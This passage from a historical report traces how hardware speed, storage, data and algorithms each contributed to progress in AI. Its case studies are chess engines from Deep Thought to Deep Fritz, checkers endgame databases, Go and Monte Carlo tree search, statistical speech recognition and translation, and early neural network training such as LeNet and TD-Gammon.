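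### From Deep Thought to Deep Blue

Hsu started work on a chess machine at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. One aim of the project was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Its successors reached about that speed ten years later:

| Machine | Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cray Blitz | 1986 | 100,000 |
| Hitech | 1986 | 120,000 |
| ChipTest | 1987 | 400,000–500,000 |
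| Deep Thought | 1990 | 750,000 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1995 | 3–5 million |
| Deep Blue | 1996 | about 100 million |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million |

In 1988 Deep Thought became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game, and the next year Hsu and Murray Campbell joined IBM. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues used the relation between speed and rating to forecast that a machine 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought would play at a level of 3400, which was 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above the highest rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They thought such a machine might beat Kasparov as soon as 1992. Kasparov replied that the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses.

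The team's 1995 estimate took that reply into account. Kasparov had easily beaten Deep Thought in a short match in 1989, when the rating gap was about 350 points. Hsu and colleagues added another 200 because Kasparov had studied the machine's games. At 200 points per ply, closing the 550-point gap meant searching about three plies deeper. That takes 6³ = 216 times as much computation, which would raise Deep Thought's speed of 700,000 positions a second to about 150 million positions a second.

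The starting point of this estimate is doubtful. In their 1990 article, the designers write that an experimental six-processor version played the 1989 match and could search more than two million positions a second. Starting from that speed, the same calculation gives over 430 million. But the experimental version played disappointingly, so its extra speed may have added little.

### How Deep Blue worked

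Hsu describes the 1997 version of Deep Blue as an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. That makes 480 chips, although Moravec gives 256. Each chip contained a move generator, an evaluation function and an alpha-beta search controller, and examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together the chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, but they averaged 200 million because it is hard to keep so many chips busy with useful parts of one search.

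A typical search of 12 plies had three stages. One processor searched the first four plies, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched those positions four plies deeper, producing about a million. The chess chips searched the last four plies and added the quiescence search. Software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so the team could use complicated rules in software without slowing the machine down.

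The most important of those rules were search extensions. A singular extension, for example, looks deeper wherever a player has only one good reply. A player about to lose a trapped piece has fewer and fewer good replies, so this rule makes the search follow that line to its end. In 1997 Deep Blue searched about 12 plies in ordinary lines and about 40 in forcing ones.

The evaluation function had a fast part and a slow part. The fast part took one clock cycle and added up the values of the pieces on their squares, along with some simple endgame rules. The slow part took 11 cycles and evaluated features such as king safety, pawn structure, pins and trapped pieces. The chip skipped the slow part when the fast score was already decisive, and at realistic search depths needed it for only about 15% of positions.

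Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions in three minutes. Without alpha-beta pruning, a search of that many positions would have covered fewer than seven plies. Schaeffer puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

It is hard to say how fast an ordinary computer would have had to be to match Deep Blue. Hsu estimated in 1999 that each position would take an ordinary computer up to 40,000 instructions, which makes Deep Blue equivalent to as much as 8 million MIPS. In 1995 the team had assumed only 2,000 to 3,000 instructions, which would give about 500,000 MIPS. Later additions to the evaluation function may explain part of the difference. Even the lower estimate is a thousand times the 500 MIPS that Moravec gives for a good AI researcher's computer in 1998.

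### How much of Deep Blue was speed

In February 1996 Kasparov and Deep Blue had two points each after four games. Kasparov had by then found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two games for a final score of 4–2. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough and that serious gaps in Deep Blue's chess knowledge had decided the match.

For the rematch, the team prioritized chess knowledge over speed, though more programming could have made the system two to four times faster. Hsu redesigned the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as possible, and grandmasters helped find weaknesses. The software could change the weight of each feature in the evaluation function, and the team adjusted these weights between games. In May 1997 Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½.

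The machine had also become twice as fast since 1996, which by the rules above would add 60 to 100 points. Judging by the results, Kasparov was about 120 points stronger in the first match and Deep Blue about 60 points stronger in the second, a change of about 180 points. Speed would then explain a third to a half of the improvement, but twelve games are far too few to establish that, and Kasparov may have played worse in 1997.

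Some practice games from early 1997 give better evidence. A hardware fault had slowed a single chess chip to 7–14% of its normal speed, so it searched about as fast as the best commercial programs on a personal computer. It won all ten of its games against two of those programs, which the number of positions examined cannot explain. However, Hsu warned that the chip kept exploiting the same weaknesses in the programs, so the scores did not show its strength against people.

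Two programs that search the same number of positions can also do different amounts of computation. In software, every feature added to the evaluation function slows down the search. Deep Blue's chip computed many features at once in separate circuits, so extra features added little time. The circuits for the slow evaluation alone took up nearly half of the chip's core. Some of Deep Blue's chess knowledge was therefore practical only because of its hardware.

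Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five reasons for Deep Blue's success: the single-chip search engine, the massively parallel system, search extensions, the complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The first two provided speed, the extensions improved the search technique, and the last two supplied chess knowledge. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, also mentions ideas and stored games but gives most weight to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore.

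Later programs needed much less speed. In November 2006, Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 on an ordinary dual-core processor. It examined 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, but reached 17 to 18 plies because it discarded more of the unpromising moves. At three minutes a move, this implies that each ply multiplied the work by only about 3.3 instead of six. A tenfold increase in speed then adds 1.9 plies instead of 1.3, so better software also made faster hardware more useful. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the top computer rating first passed the highest human rating in 2006.

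### Checkers and the value of memory

In checkers, programs gained as much from storage as from speed. Schaeffer began the checkers program Chinook at the University of Alberta in 1989. Besides searching forward, it used endgame databases, which record whether each position with only a few pieces left is a win, a loss or a draw. A computer builds such a database backwards:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move has no legal move as a loss for that player.
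2. It marks a position as a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer completes the smaller databases first. When Chinook's forward search reached a position in the database, the program used the exact result instead of an estimate. It could then play perfectly from that position, even if the outcome was dozens of moves away, too far ahead for a search to reach.

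Checkers has 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces, and Chinook's developers compressed the results for these positions into about six gigabytes. At the disk prices David Isenberg collected, that much space cost $60,000 in 1990 and $60 in 2000.

In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, who had dominated the game for four decades. Tinsley won four games and Chinook won two, with 33 draws. In their 1994 rematch, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook became the first program to hold a world championship in a game of skill.

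Schaeffer's group later extended the databases to ten pieces, which brought them to 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. In 2007 the group announced that it had solved checkers and that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Dozens of computers had worked forward from the start of the game until every line that mattered reached the database or another proven result. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, although checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Alpha-beta's principle made this possible, because a proof needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves.

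### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

Faster computers helped much less in Go, in which two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points to surround territory. After one move by each player, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. If a typical position offers 250 moves, searching one ply deeper with alpha-beta takes at least 16 times as long, so a computer ten times faster can search at most 0.8 plies deeper in the same time.

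The larger obstacle in Go was evaluating positions. Counting pieces gives a useful first estimate in chess, but the value of a group of stones in Go depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may take dozens of moves to settle. Searching one ply deeper helps little if the program cannot judge the positions it reaches. TD-Gammon learned a strong evaluation function for backgammon in the early 1990s by playing against itself, but similar attempts in Go produced only weak programs. In 1999 Hsu thought Go might stay well beyond the reach of computers for the near future.

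The breakthrough came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a position by playing many games from it to the end, largely at random. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves through the tree it has built so far.
2. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the game out from there with quick, partly random moves.
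4. It records the winner at every position along the path.

In the first step, the program must balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. A common rule picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that one move has won 60 of 100 games and another 5 of 10. The first gets 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries the second move next. As the number of trials grows, the second term shrinks and the program concentrates on the moves that win most often.

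This method needs no hand-written evaluation function, and it improves with more computation. A winning rate estimated from 100 random games has a typical error of five percentage points, while 10,000 games reduce the error to half a point. More games also deepen the tree along the most promising lines of play. Many processors can play out games at the same time, which suited the multicore computers of the period.

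According to Thompson and colleagues, the new method brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small 9-by-9 board. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional on the full board with a nine-stone head start. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo later combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue.

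They also find that, since 1990, Go programs with ten times as much computing power have been 246 Elo points stronger on average, nearly the same difference as in chess. But computing power explains only 49% of the variation in the strength of Go programs, compared with 88% for chess. The programs with the most computing power also had the newest methods, so the 246 points don't measure the gain from running one program on a faster machine. Today the best programs play chess, checkers and Go far better than any human.

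## Speech recognition and translation from large amounts of data

Like chess programs, the speech recognizers and translation programs of the 1990s and 2000s searched a huge number of candidates for the one with the best score. But their developers estimated the scores from recordings and texts instead of writing scoring rules by hand, so the programs needed large collections of examples as well as fast computers.

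### How a statistical speech recognizer works

A recognizer looks for the word sequence W that is most probable given the sound X. By Bayes' rule, this is the sequence with the highest value of

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor comes from the acoustic model and measures how well the words fit the sound. The second comes from the language model and measures how likely people are to say those words. "Two", "too" and "to" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them.

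The recognizer works in four steps, for which Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, give typical settings:

1. It cuts the sound into frames. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds and covers about 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. For each frame, the program computes a short list of numbers that describe how strong the sound is at different frequencies.
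2. A hidden Markov model scores the possible sounds. The model treats speech as a process that moves through a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel, where the next state depends only on the current one. Each state has a probability distribution over the numbers in a frame. The states are "hidden" because the recognizer observes only the sound.
3. An n-gram model scores the word sequence. It estimates the probability of each word from the n − 1 words before it. A trigram model (n = 3) divides the number of times that "the red wheelbarrow" occurs in a large text by the number of times that "the red" occurs.
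4. A search finds the path through the states with the highest total score.

Words are chains of sounds and sentences are chains of words, so all the models fit together into one very large hidden Markov model. Trying every sentence is impossible, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁸⁶ sequences of 20 words. Viterbi search avoids this by keeping only the best path into each state. If V(t, j) is the score of the best path that ends in state j at frame t, then

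V(t, j) = max over i of [V(t − 1, i) × a(i, j)] × b(j, t)

where a(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and b(j, t) is the probability that state j produces the sound in frame t. The program can forget all the worse paths into a state, because whatever follows would multiply the score of every path into that state by the same factor. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the recording.

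Most recognizers also use a beam. After each frame, they drop every state that scores far below the best one. A narrow beam saves time but may discard the correct sentence because of one unclear sound near the start.

### Where speed and memory enter

Developers measure a recognizer's speed by its real-time factor, which is the processing time divided by the length of the recording. A program that takes ten minutes to transcribe one minute of speech has a real-time factor of 10. Live dictation needs a factor of 1 or less. When single processors were getting 52% faster each year, hardware alone could cut the factor from 10 to 1 in about five and a half years.

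Suppose a recognizer has a vocabulary of 20,000 words, with seven sounds in each word and three states in each sound. It then has 420,000 states, which require 42 million updates per second of speech. A beam that keeps 1% of the states reduces this to 420,000 updates. The program must also compare each frame with its sound distributions. If it has 2,000 of these, each a mixture of eight bell-shaped curves over 39 numbers, comparing a frame with all of them takes 624,000 steps. That is 62 million steps per second of speech, which would take a 1-MIPS computer at least a minute. Real programs saved time by scoring only the states within the beam.

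Language models mainly need memory. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion different trigrams. A program stores only those that occur in its training text, but their number grows with the text.

Training takes the most computation. The usual method starts with rough guesses for the probabilities, uses them to estimate which state produced each frame, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates and repeats. One hundred hours of speech contain 36 million frames. If the computer takes an hour to process an hour of speech and the method makes ten passes through the data, training takes six weeks. A computer 50 times as fast finishes in 20 hours, so researchers can test a new idea every day.

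### From research systems to dictation software

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, recommended that speech recognizers use many more sources of knowledge, from acoustics to the meaning of sentences. Hearsay, the first system Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built along these lines, had a separate module for each kind of knowledge. According to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, the group chose chess as its subject because the game has a well-defined vocabulary and syntax.

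James and Janet Baker took a different approach at Carnegie Mellon in 1974 with a system called Dragon, which used a single hidden Markov process for everything. Linguists objected that no natural language is a Markov process, and many AI researchers doubted that such a simple model could represent higher-level knowledge. Huang and colleagues answer that the model is only an approximation, and that the designer can include earlier words in the definition of the state if they matter for the next one. Including more history requires more states, and therefore more computation.

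Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, introduced beam search in 1976 and recognized 1,011 words. The fastest computer then available for routine speech research was a PDP-10 with four megabytes of memory. That year, Reddy predicted that a system for connected speech would cost $20,000 within ten years. Such products took longer to arrive, but they cost much less.

Sphinx (1987) recognized continuous speech from people whose voices were not in its training data, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA's tests in this period used a small artificial language of queries about ships. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives an example that begins "Show locations and C-ratings for all deployed subs".

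Sphinx-II followed in 1992 and had the best accuracy in DARPA's evaluation that year. States that sounded alike shared distributions, so each distribution had more training examples and there were fewer distributions to compute. Moravec writes that the system ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuitry and had a vocabulary of several thousand words. It was trained on hundreds of hours of speech, which thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon had recorded in return for pizza and ice cream.

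Personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997, when Dragon Systems (the Bakers' company) and IBM began selling programs for continuous dictation. Earlier dictation software for personal computers had made users pause after every word, which marked where each word ended and let the program look words up one at a time. Personal computers thus became comparable to the hardware of the 1992 demonstration about five years later. The comparison is rough, because signal-processing chips are faster than general processors at some tasks and useless for others. The task also differed, since the products had much larger vocabularies but could adapt to a single user's voice.

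Dragon planned around the growth of computer speed. For decades its stated aim was to produce the best recognizer that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Huang and colleagues write that the company succeeded by simplifying algorithms to get more accuracy from a given amount of computation, not by inventing radically better ones. Their judgment carries weight because James Baker, a co-author, ran the company.

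### What speech researchers credit

In *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009) begin their review with Moore's law, which they take to mean that the computation a fixed sum buys doubles every 12 to 18 months. They say faster computers helped mainly by letting researchers run increasingly complex algorithms and still finish a meaningful experiment in less than a day. They also credit shared collections of speech, the standard tests run by the US standards agency NIST and others, and long-term DARPA funding.

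Shared tests mattered because all groups trained and tested their programs on the same recordings. The usual measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If one group's error rate fell, the others could see which change had caused it and copy it.

Baker and colleagues consider the hidden Markov model the most important advance in speech recognition methods. It was still dominant more than 30 years after its introduction. They write that the simplest and best way to improve a recognizer is to train it on more of the kind of speech it will have to recognize.

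Huang and colleagues find that the basic methods for training and search changed little in 40 years, while the computing power used in training grew about a millionfold. They give most credit to the combination of statistical learning, computing infrastructure and massive data. Neither review measures how much each contributed, which could be done, for example, by running an old recognizer on a new computer.

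The dates suggest that hardware played a large role, since the hidden Markov model and beam search both existed by 1976, about 20 years before continuous dictation software went on sale. But researchers also improved the methods during those years. They represented the sound in each frame better, shared distributions between states, trained models to separate easily confused words and adapted them to individual speakers. The 1976 Harpy system would have run fast on a 1997 computer, but it would still have recognized only 1,011 words and had little training data.

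After 2004, speech recognition gained less from new processors. Huang and colleagues note that designers had mostly ignored parallel computing because single processors had improved so reliably. The designers' fastest search methods ran one step at a time and would have to be completely rethought to run on many cores.

### Statistical translation

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, when computers were too slow and too little text was machine-readable. A group at IBM revived the idea in the late 1980s. The researchers applied the methods of speech recognition to translation, according to the introduction to Brown and Mercer's talk *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013). *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) reported the group's initial results for French to English.

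To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(f | e) × P(e)

The formula is the same as for speech, with the French sentence in place of the sound. The language model P(e) prefers good English, and the translation model P(f | e) prefers English that has the same meaning as the French. IBM's third translation model has four kinds of parameters, which the Google researchers Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) summarize in a patent application:

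- the probability that an English word produces a particular French word, such as "bonjour" for "hello"
- the probability that an English word produces no French word, or one, two or more
- the probability that a word in one position of the English sentence leads to a word in a given position of the French one
- the probability of a French word that corresponds to nothing in the English.

The program learns these probabilities from a parallel text, such as the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which are published in English and French. The text shows which sentences correspond but not which words. The program could calculate the probabilities by counting matched words, but it needs the probabilities to match the words. It therefore starts with a guess and improves it, much as in training a speech recognizer.

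Take a text with only two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". If the program starts with equal probabilities and uses only the first kind of parameter, its estimates for the word "the" change like this:

| French word | Start | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| maison | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
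| fleur | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

"La" becomes a better match for "the" because the two words occur together in both pairs. This makes "maison" a better match for "house", which in turn strengthens the link between "la" and "the". The program learns these matches without a dictionary, but it needs a lot of computation. Two sentences of 20 words each have 400 possible word pairings, so a million such sentence pairs have 400 million, and the program must update all of them on every pass. The full model needs much more computation because it also depends on how the words fit together across the sentence.

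### Trillion-word language models

The translation model needs parallel text, which is scarce, but the language model needs only English, and by the 2000s the web contained an enormous amount of it. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). The largest model contained 300 billion n-grams. At ten bytes each, these would fill three terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so the group divided them among many machines.

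The size of the text also affected the choice of method. Even a very large text lacks most of the word sequences that a translator might want to use, and a plain count would give these a probability of zero. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the best standard remedy, takes a little probability from sequences that do occur and spreads it over those that don't, in such a way that all the probabilities still add up to one. That takes a lot of bookkeeping over the whole collection. Brants and colleagues replaced it with a cruder rule, which they called Stupid Backoff. If "the red wheelbarrow" occurs in the text, its score is

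count("the red wheelbarrow") / count("the red")

and if it doesn't, the score is

α × count("red wheelbarrow") / count("red")

where α is a fixed penalty below one. If "red wheelbarrow" is missing too, the program applies the penalty again and uses the frequency of "wheelbarrow" alone. The scores do not add up to one, but the translator only needs to compare candidates.

This rule is easy to run in parallel. The patent application describes a system that assigns n-grams to machines by their first two words, so that both counts needed for a division are on the same machine. Brants and colleagues found that Stupid Backoff came close to the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of training text grew. The simpler method was a good choice only because they had so much data.

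Seven years earlier, Rosenfeld (2000) had expected extra text to bring little further improvement. An informal IBM estimate was that two-word models stop improving after several hundred million words of text, and three-word models after a few billion. Both figures could be right, because longer sequences are rarer and need more text. Google's 2006 collection of counts, for example, included sequences of up to five words. More text therefore helped partly because more memory allowed models to use longer sequences.

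Translation researchers measure quality by the BLEU score, which compares the word sequences in a program's output with those in human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. A later group that built similar models from another large crawl of the web gained 0.5 to 1.4 points. Better methods could raise scores by as much. *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) reports a gain of over two points when a strong system chose among its candidate translations using a different kind of language model, one that represents words as points in a continuous space.

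### More data or better algorithms

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) tested how existing algorithms would perform with much more text before working on better ones. They were trying to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft. The task was to choose the right word from a set that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies examples that need no hand labeling, because its author has already chosen the correct word.

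"Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation" (Banko and Brill, 2001) compared several learning programs on choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". The programs were trained on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task, and tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. No program's accuracy had levelled off by a billion words.

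A companion paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. One program, which did little more than count which words came directly before and after each choice, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Rankings from the small collections that most researchers used therefore did not hold for large ones.

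Algorithms still mattered. The programs differed even at a billion words, and another could not run on more than 100 million. The models also grew with the text and needed more memory. When Banko and Brill examined the remaining errors of one program, they judged that more text might fix 57% of them. Another 42% depended on context that the program did not use, such as the structure of the whole sentence, so more text would not help.

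The free examples were also unusual, because many tasks need people to label the data. For such tasks, Banko and Brill tried training programs on a million correctly labelled words and letting them label the rest themselves. When the programs had to choose between "then" and "than", this raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but accuracy fell to 95.9% with 500 million. Training on a billion correctly labelled words gave 98.8%.

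*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) attributes the success of speech recognition and translation to the large number of existing examples of each task. Both tasks are harder than, say, sorting documents by subject, but people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes. Sentences marked with their grammatical structure are scarcer, because few people produce them unless a researcher pays them to.

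The three Google researchers also argue that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less data. Translation programs of the time mostly memorized how particular phrases translate, and used general rules only where those worked better, as with dates and numbers. In another example, a program filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It worked badly with thousands of photographs to choose from and well with millions. They conclude that in many tasks people make only a limited number of distinctions, so a billion or so examples can cover most of what a program needs.

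The comparison is a little unfair because it gives elaborate models less data. In practice they often had less because running them on more would have taken too much computation. A method that only counts words takes time proportional to the length of the text and is easy to divide among machines, so the computers of 2009 could run it on the whole web.

### Whether data was a separate cause

Cheap storage was necessary for all of this. The table applies the disk prices that David Isenberg collected to four collections, assuming six bytes per word and uncompressed speech:

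| Collection | Size | Disk cost in 1990 | In 2000 | In 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million words | 6 megabytes | $60 | 6 cents | under 1 cent |
| One billion words | 6 gigabytes | $60,000 | $60 | 60 cents |
| 100 hours of speech | 11.5 gigabytes | $115,000 | $115 | $1.15 |
| One trillion words | 6 terabytes | $60 million | $60,000 | $600 |

Processing was also a limit. The Brown Corpus is a collection of a million English words from the 1960s, and sorting them into a list took 17 hours on an IBM computer with about 40 kilobytes of memory. The web text exists because hundreds of millions of people had computers and network connections. The amount of raw text therefore grew mostly because computing became cheaper.

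The supply of labelled data did not grow with hardware in the same way. Banko and Brill found that the average training collection in papers at a workshop devoted to very large corpora hardly changed between 1995 and 2000, while disk space became about 30 times cheaper. Labelling was expensive because it required human work. They estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word text would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, even if a program had already labelled 95% of the words correctly.

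Some of the most useful collections also came from decisions that had nothing to do with computers. Canada publishes its parliamentary debates in two languages because of its language laws, and the United Nations publishes its proceedings in six. DARPA and other agencies paid for recordings and transcripts of speech. Without these texts and recordings, translation and speech recognition would probably have improved later, even with the same hardware. Data was partly a separate cause of progress from hardware, more so for transcribed speech and parallel text than for the text behind the trillion-word language models.

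From about 2010, neural networks began to replace these systems. Speech researchers first used them only to score sounds, and Huang and colleagues point out that this let the researchers keep the hidden Markov models and search methods they had developed over decades. Networks that convert sound to text on their own followed from 2014, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. Translation moved to neural networks at about the same time. Halevy and colleagues had advised against abstract representations that do not correspond to words, because they are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Neural networks learn such representations, and with enough computing power to train them on very large collections, they did better than methods based on counting words.

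## Training neural networks

The translation programs and speech recognizers of the 1990s learned mostly from counts, such as how often one word followed another. A neural network learns by making a long series of small corrections to thousands or millions of numbers, which takes far more computation. Researchers had the standard method, backpropagation, by the mid-1980s, but for most of the next 25 years they had only enough computing power to train small networks with it.

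A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, usually an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into a narrow range. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel and the last layer has ten outputs, one for each digit. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before it.

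### How backpropagation works and what it costs

Several people invented backpropagation independently. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made it popular. For each training example, the program takes four steps:

1. It computes the layers in order, from the input to the output.
2. It compares the output with the correct answer.
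3. It works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates how much each unit contributed to the error.
4. It changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The smallest example is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output, without the S-shaped curve. If the input is 1 and the two weights are 0.5 and 2, the output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. Suppose the correct answer is 2, so the output is 1 too low. The second weight's input was 0.5, so its correction is proportional to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The hidden unit affects the output through a weight of 2, so its share of the error is 1 × 2 = 2, and the first weight's correction is proportional to 2 × 1 = 2. Adding a tenth of these amounts changes the weights to 0.7 and 2.05 and raises the output to about 1.44.

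In a fully connected network, each weight takes part in three calculations for every example. The forward pass multiplies an input by the weight and adds the product to a sum. The backward pass multiplies an error by the weight and adds the product to another sum. The correction multiplies an error by an input and adds the product to the weight. That makes six operations, so the training compute is approximately

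C ≈ 6 × W × N × P

for W weights, N examples and P passes through the data. The first layer needs only four operations per weight, because no layer below it needs an error signal. The S-shaped curve adds work for each unit, not for each weight, and a large network has hundreds of weights per unit.

Training a network with one million weights for 20 passes through 60,000 examples takes 7.2 trillion FLOP. A 1990 workstation running at a million FLOP per second would have needed 83 days. Nvidia's GTX 480, a graphics processor from 2010, could perform at most about 1.3 trillion FLOP per second. A program that reached a tenth of that speed would finish the training in 55 seconds.

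To reach even a tenth of a graphics processor's maximum speed, the program has to run many examples through the network at once and apply their combined correction. It then computes each layer by multiplying two large tables of numbers, and the processor can divide this work among its arithmetic units. If the program corrects the weights after every example, most of the units are idle.

### Reading digits with convolutional networks

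Yann LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto for a year, then moved to Bell Laboratories in 1988. There he, Boser and colleagues trained a network to read digits from US mail (*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, 1989). The network was one of the first practical ones in which backpropagation set all the weights. People had tuned some of the weights in earlier networks by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

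LeCun's networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector at every position in the image. A detector for a vertical stroke is useful anywhere in a digit, so the network need not learn a separate one for each position. This reduces the number of weights and training examples needed, but not the computation. In the first layer of a later network, LeNet-5, six detectors each cover a 5 × 5 pixel patch and run at 28 × 28 positions. The layer has only 156 weights but 122,304 connections, and the computer has to process every connection. For a convolutional network, W in the formula must therefore be the number of connections.

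The 1989 network had 9,760 weights and about 64,000 connections. It was trained with 23 passes through 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, or about 64 billion FLOP. Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* describes the computer as a Sun-4/260 workstation with a 16.67-megahertz processor and 64 megabytes of memory. Training took three days, so the workstation averaged about 250,000 FLOP per second. The trained network misread 5% of 2,007 test digits. Some mistakes were unavoidable because both the training and test sets contained ambiguous and even wrongly labelled digits, as Le Cun, Boser and colleagues note in a companion paper.

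Nine years later, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) presented LeNet-5, a network with 345,308 connections. Training took 20 passes through 60,000 images, or about 2.5 trillion FLOP, and ran for two to three days on a single 200-megahertz processor. That implies 10 to 14 million FLOP per second, 40 to 60 times the 1989 rate. A single processor improving by 50% a year would have become 38 times as fast over that period, so ordinary hardware progress explains most of the increase.

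LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits. Adding randomly distorted copies of the training images lowered its error to 0.8% with the same amount of training. On the same test, LeNet-1, a smaller network designed around 1989, misread 1.7%, and LeNet-4, with about 260,000 connections, misread 1.1%. A bigger network was not enough by itself, since a fully connected network with 300 hidden units misread 4.7% despite having more weights than LeNet-5.

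LeCun and colleagues write that LeNet-1 suited the technology of 1989 just as LeNet-5 suited that of 1998. In 1989, a network like LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed, so nobody considered it. At the Sun workstation's speed, LeNet-5's full 20 passes through the training data would have taken almost four months, though the test error settled after about ten passes.

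NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built LeNet-5 into systems that read millions of bank cheques. Engineers had put earlier versions of the network on special chips that read over 1,000 characters a second, but LeCun and colleagues expected improvements in ordinary computers to quickly make such chips obsolete. Robotics groups had the same experience with special-purpose vision machines.

### TD-Gammon

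At IBM, Gerald Tesauro used backpropagation to train a neural network to play backgammon without examples from people. Deep search is impractical in backgammon because there are 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each, so each additional ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the alternative of using the computation beforehand to train a good evaluation function.

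The network, TD-Gammon, estimates each player's chances of winning from a given position. During training, the program plays both sides. It scores the positions that each legal move would produce and picks the move with the best score. After every move, it changes the weights so that the estimate for the previous position comes closer to the estimate for the new one. If the network gave White a 60% chance of winning in one position and 70% in the next, the first estimate was probably too low. After the last move, the program uses the actual result in place of an estimate, and over many games this information spreads back to earlier positions.

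The first games are nearly random and can last thousands of moves. In a few thousand games the network learns simple tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces, and after several tens of thousands it learns subtler ones. Tesauro found that larger networks and more games both improved play substantially.

*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, lists the program's matches against leading human players:

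| Version | Training games | Lookahead | Result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | none | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 plies | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 plies | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 plies | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

In backgammon, a one-ply search scores only the positions right after the program's own move. A two-ply search also includes the opponent's possible rolls and replies.

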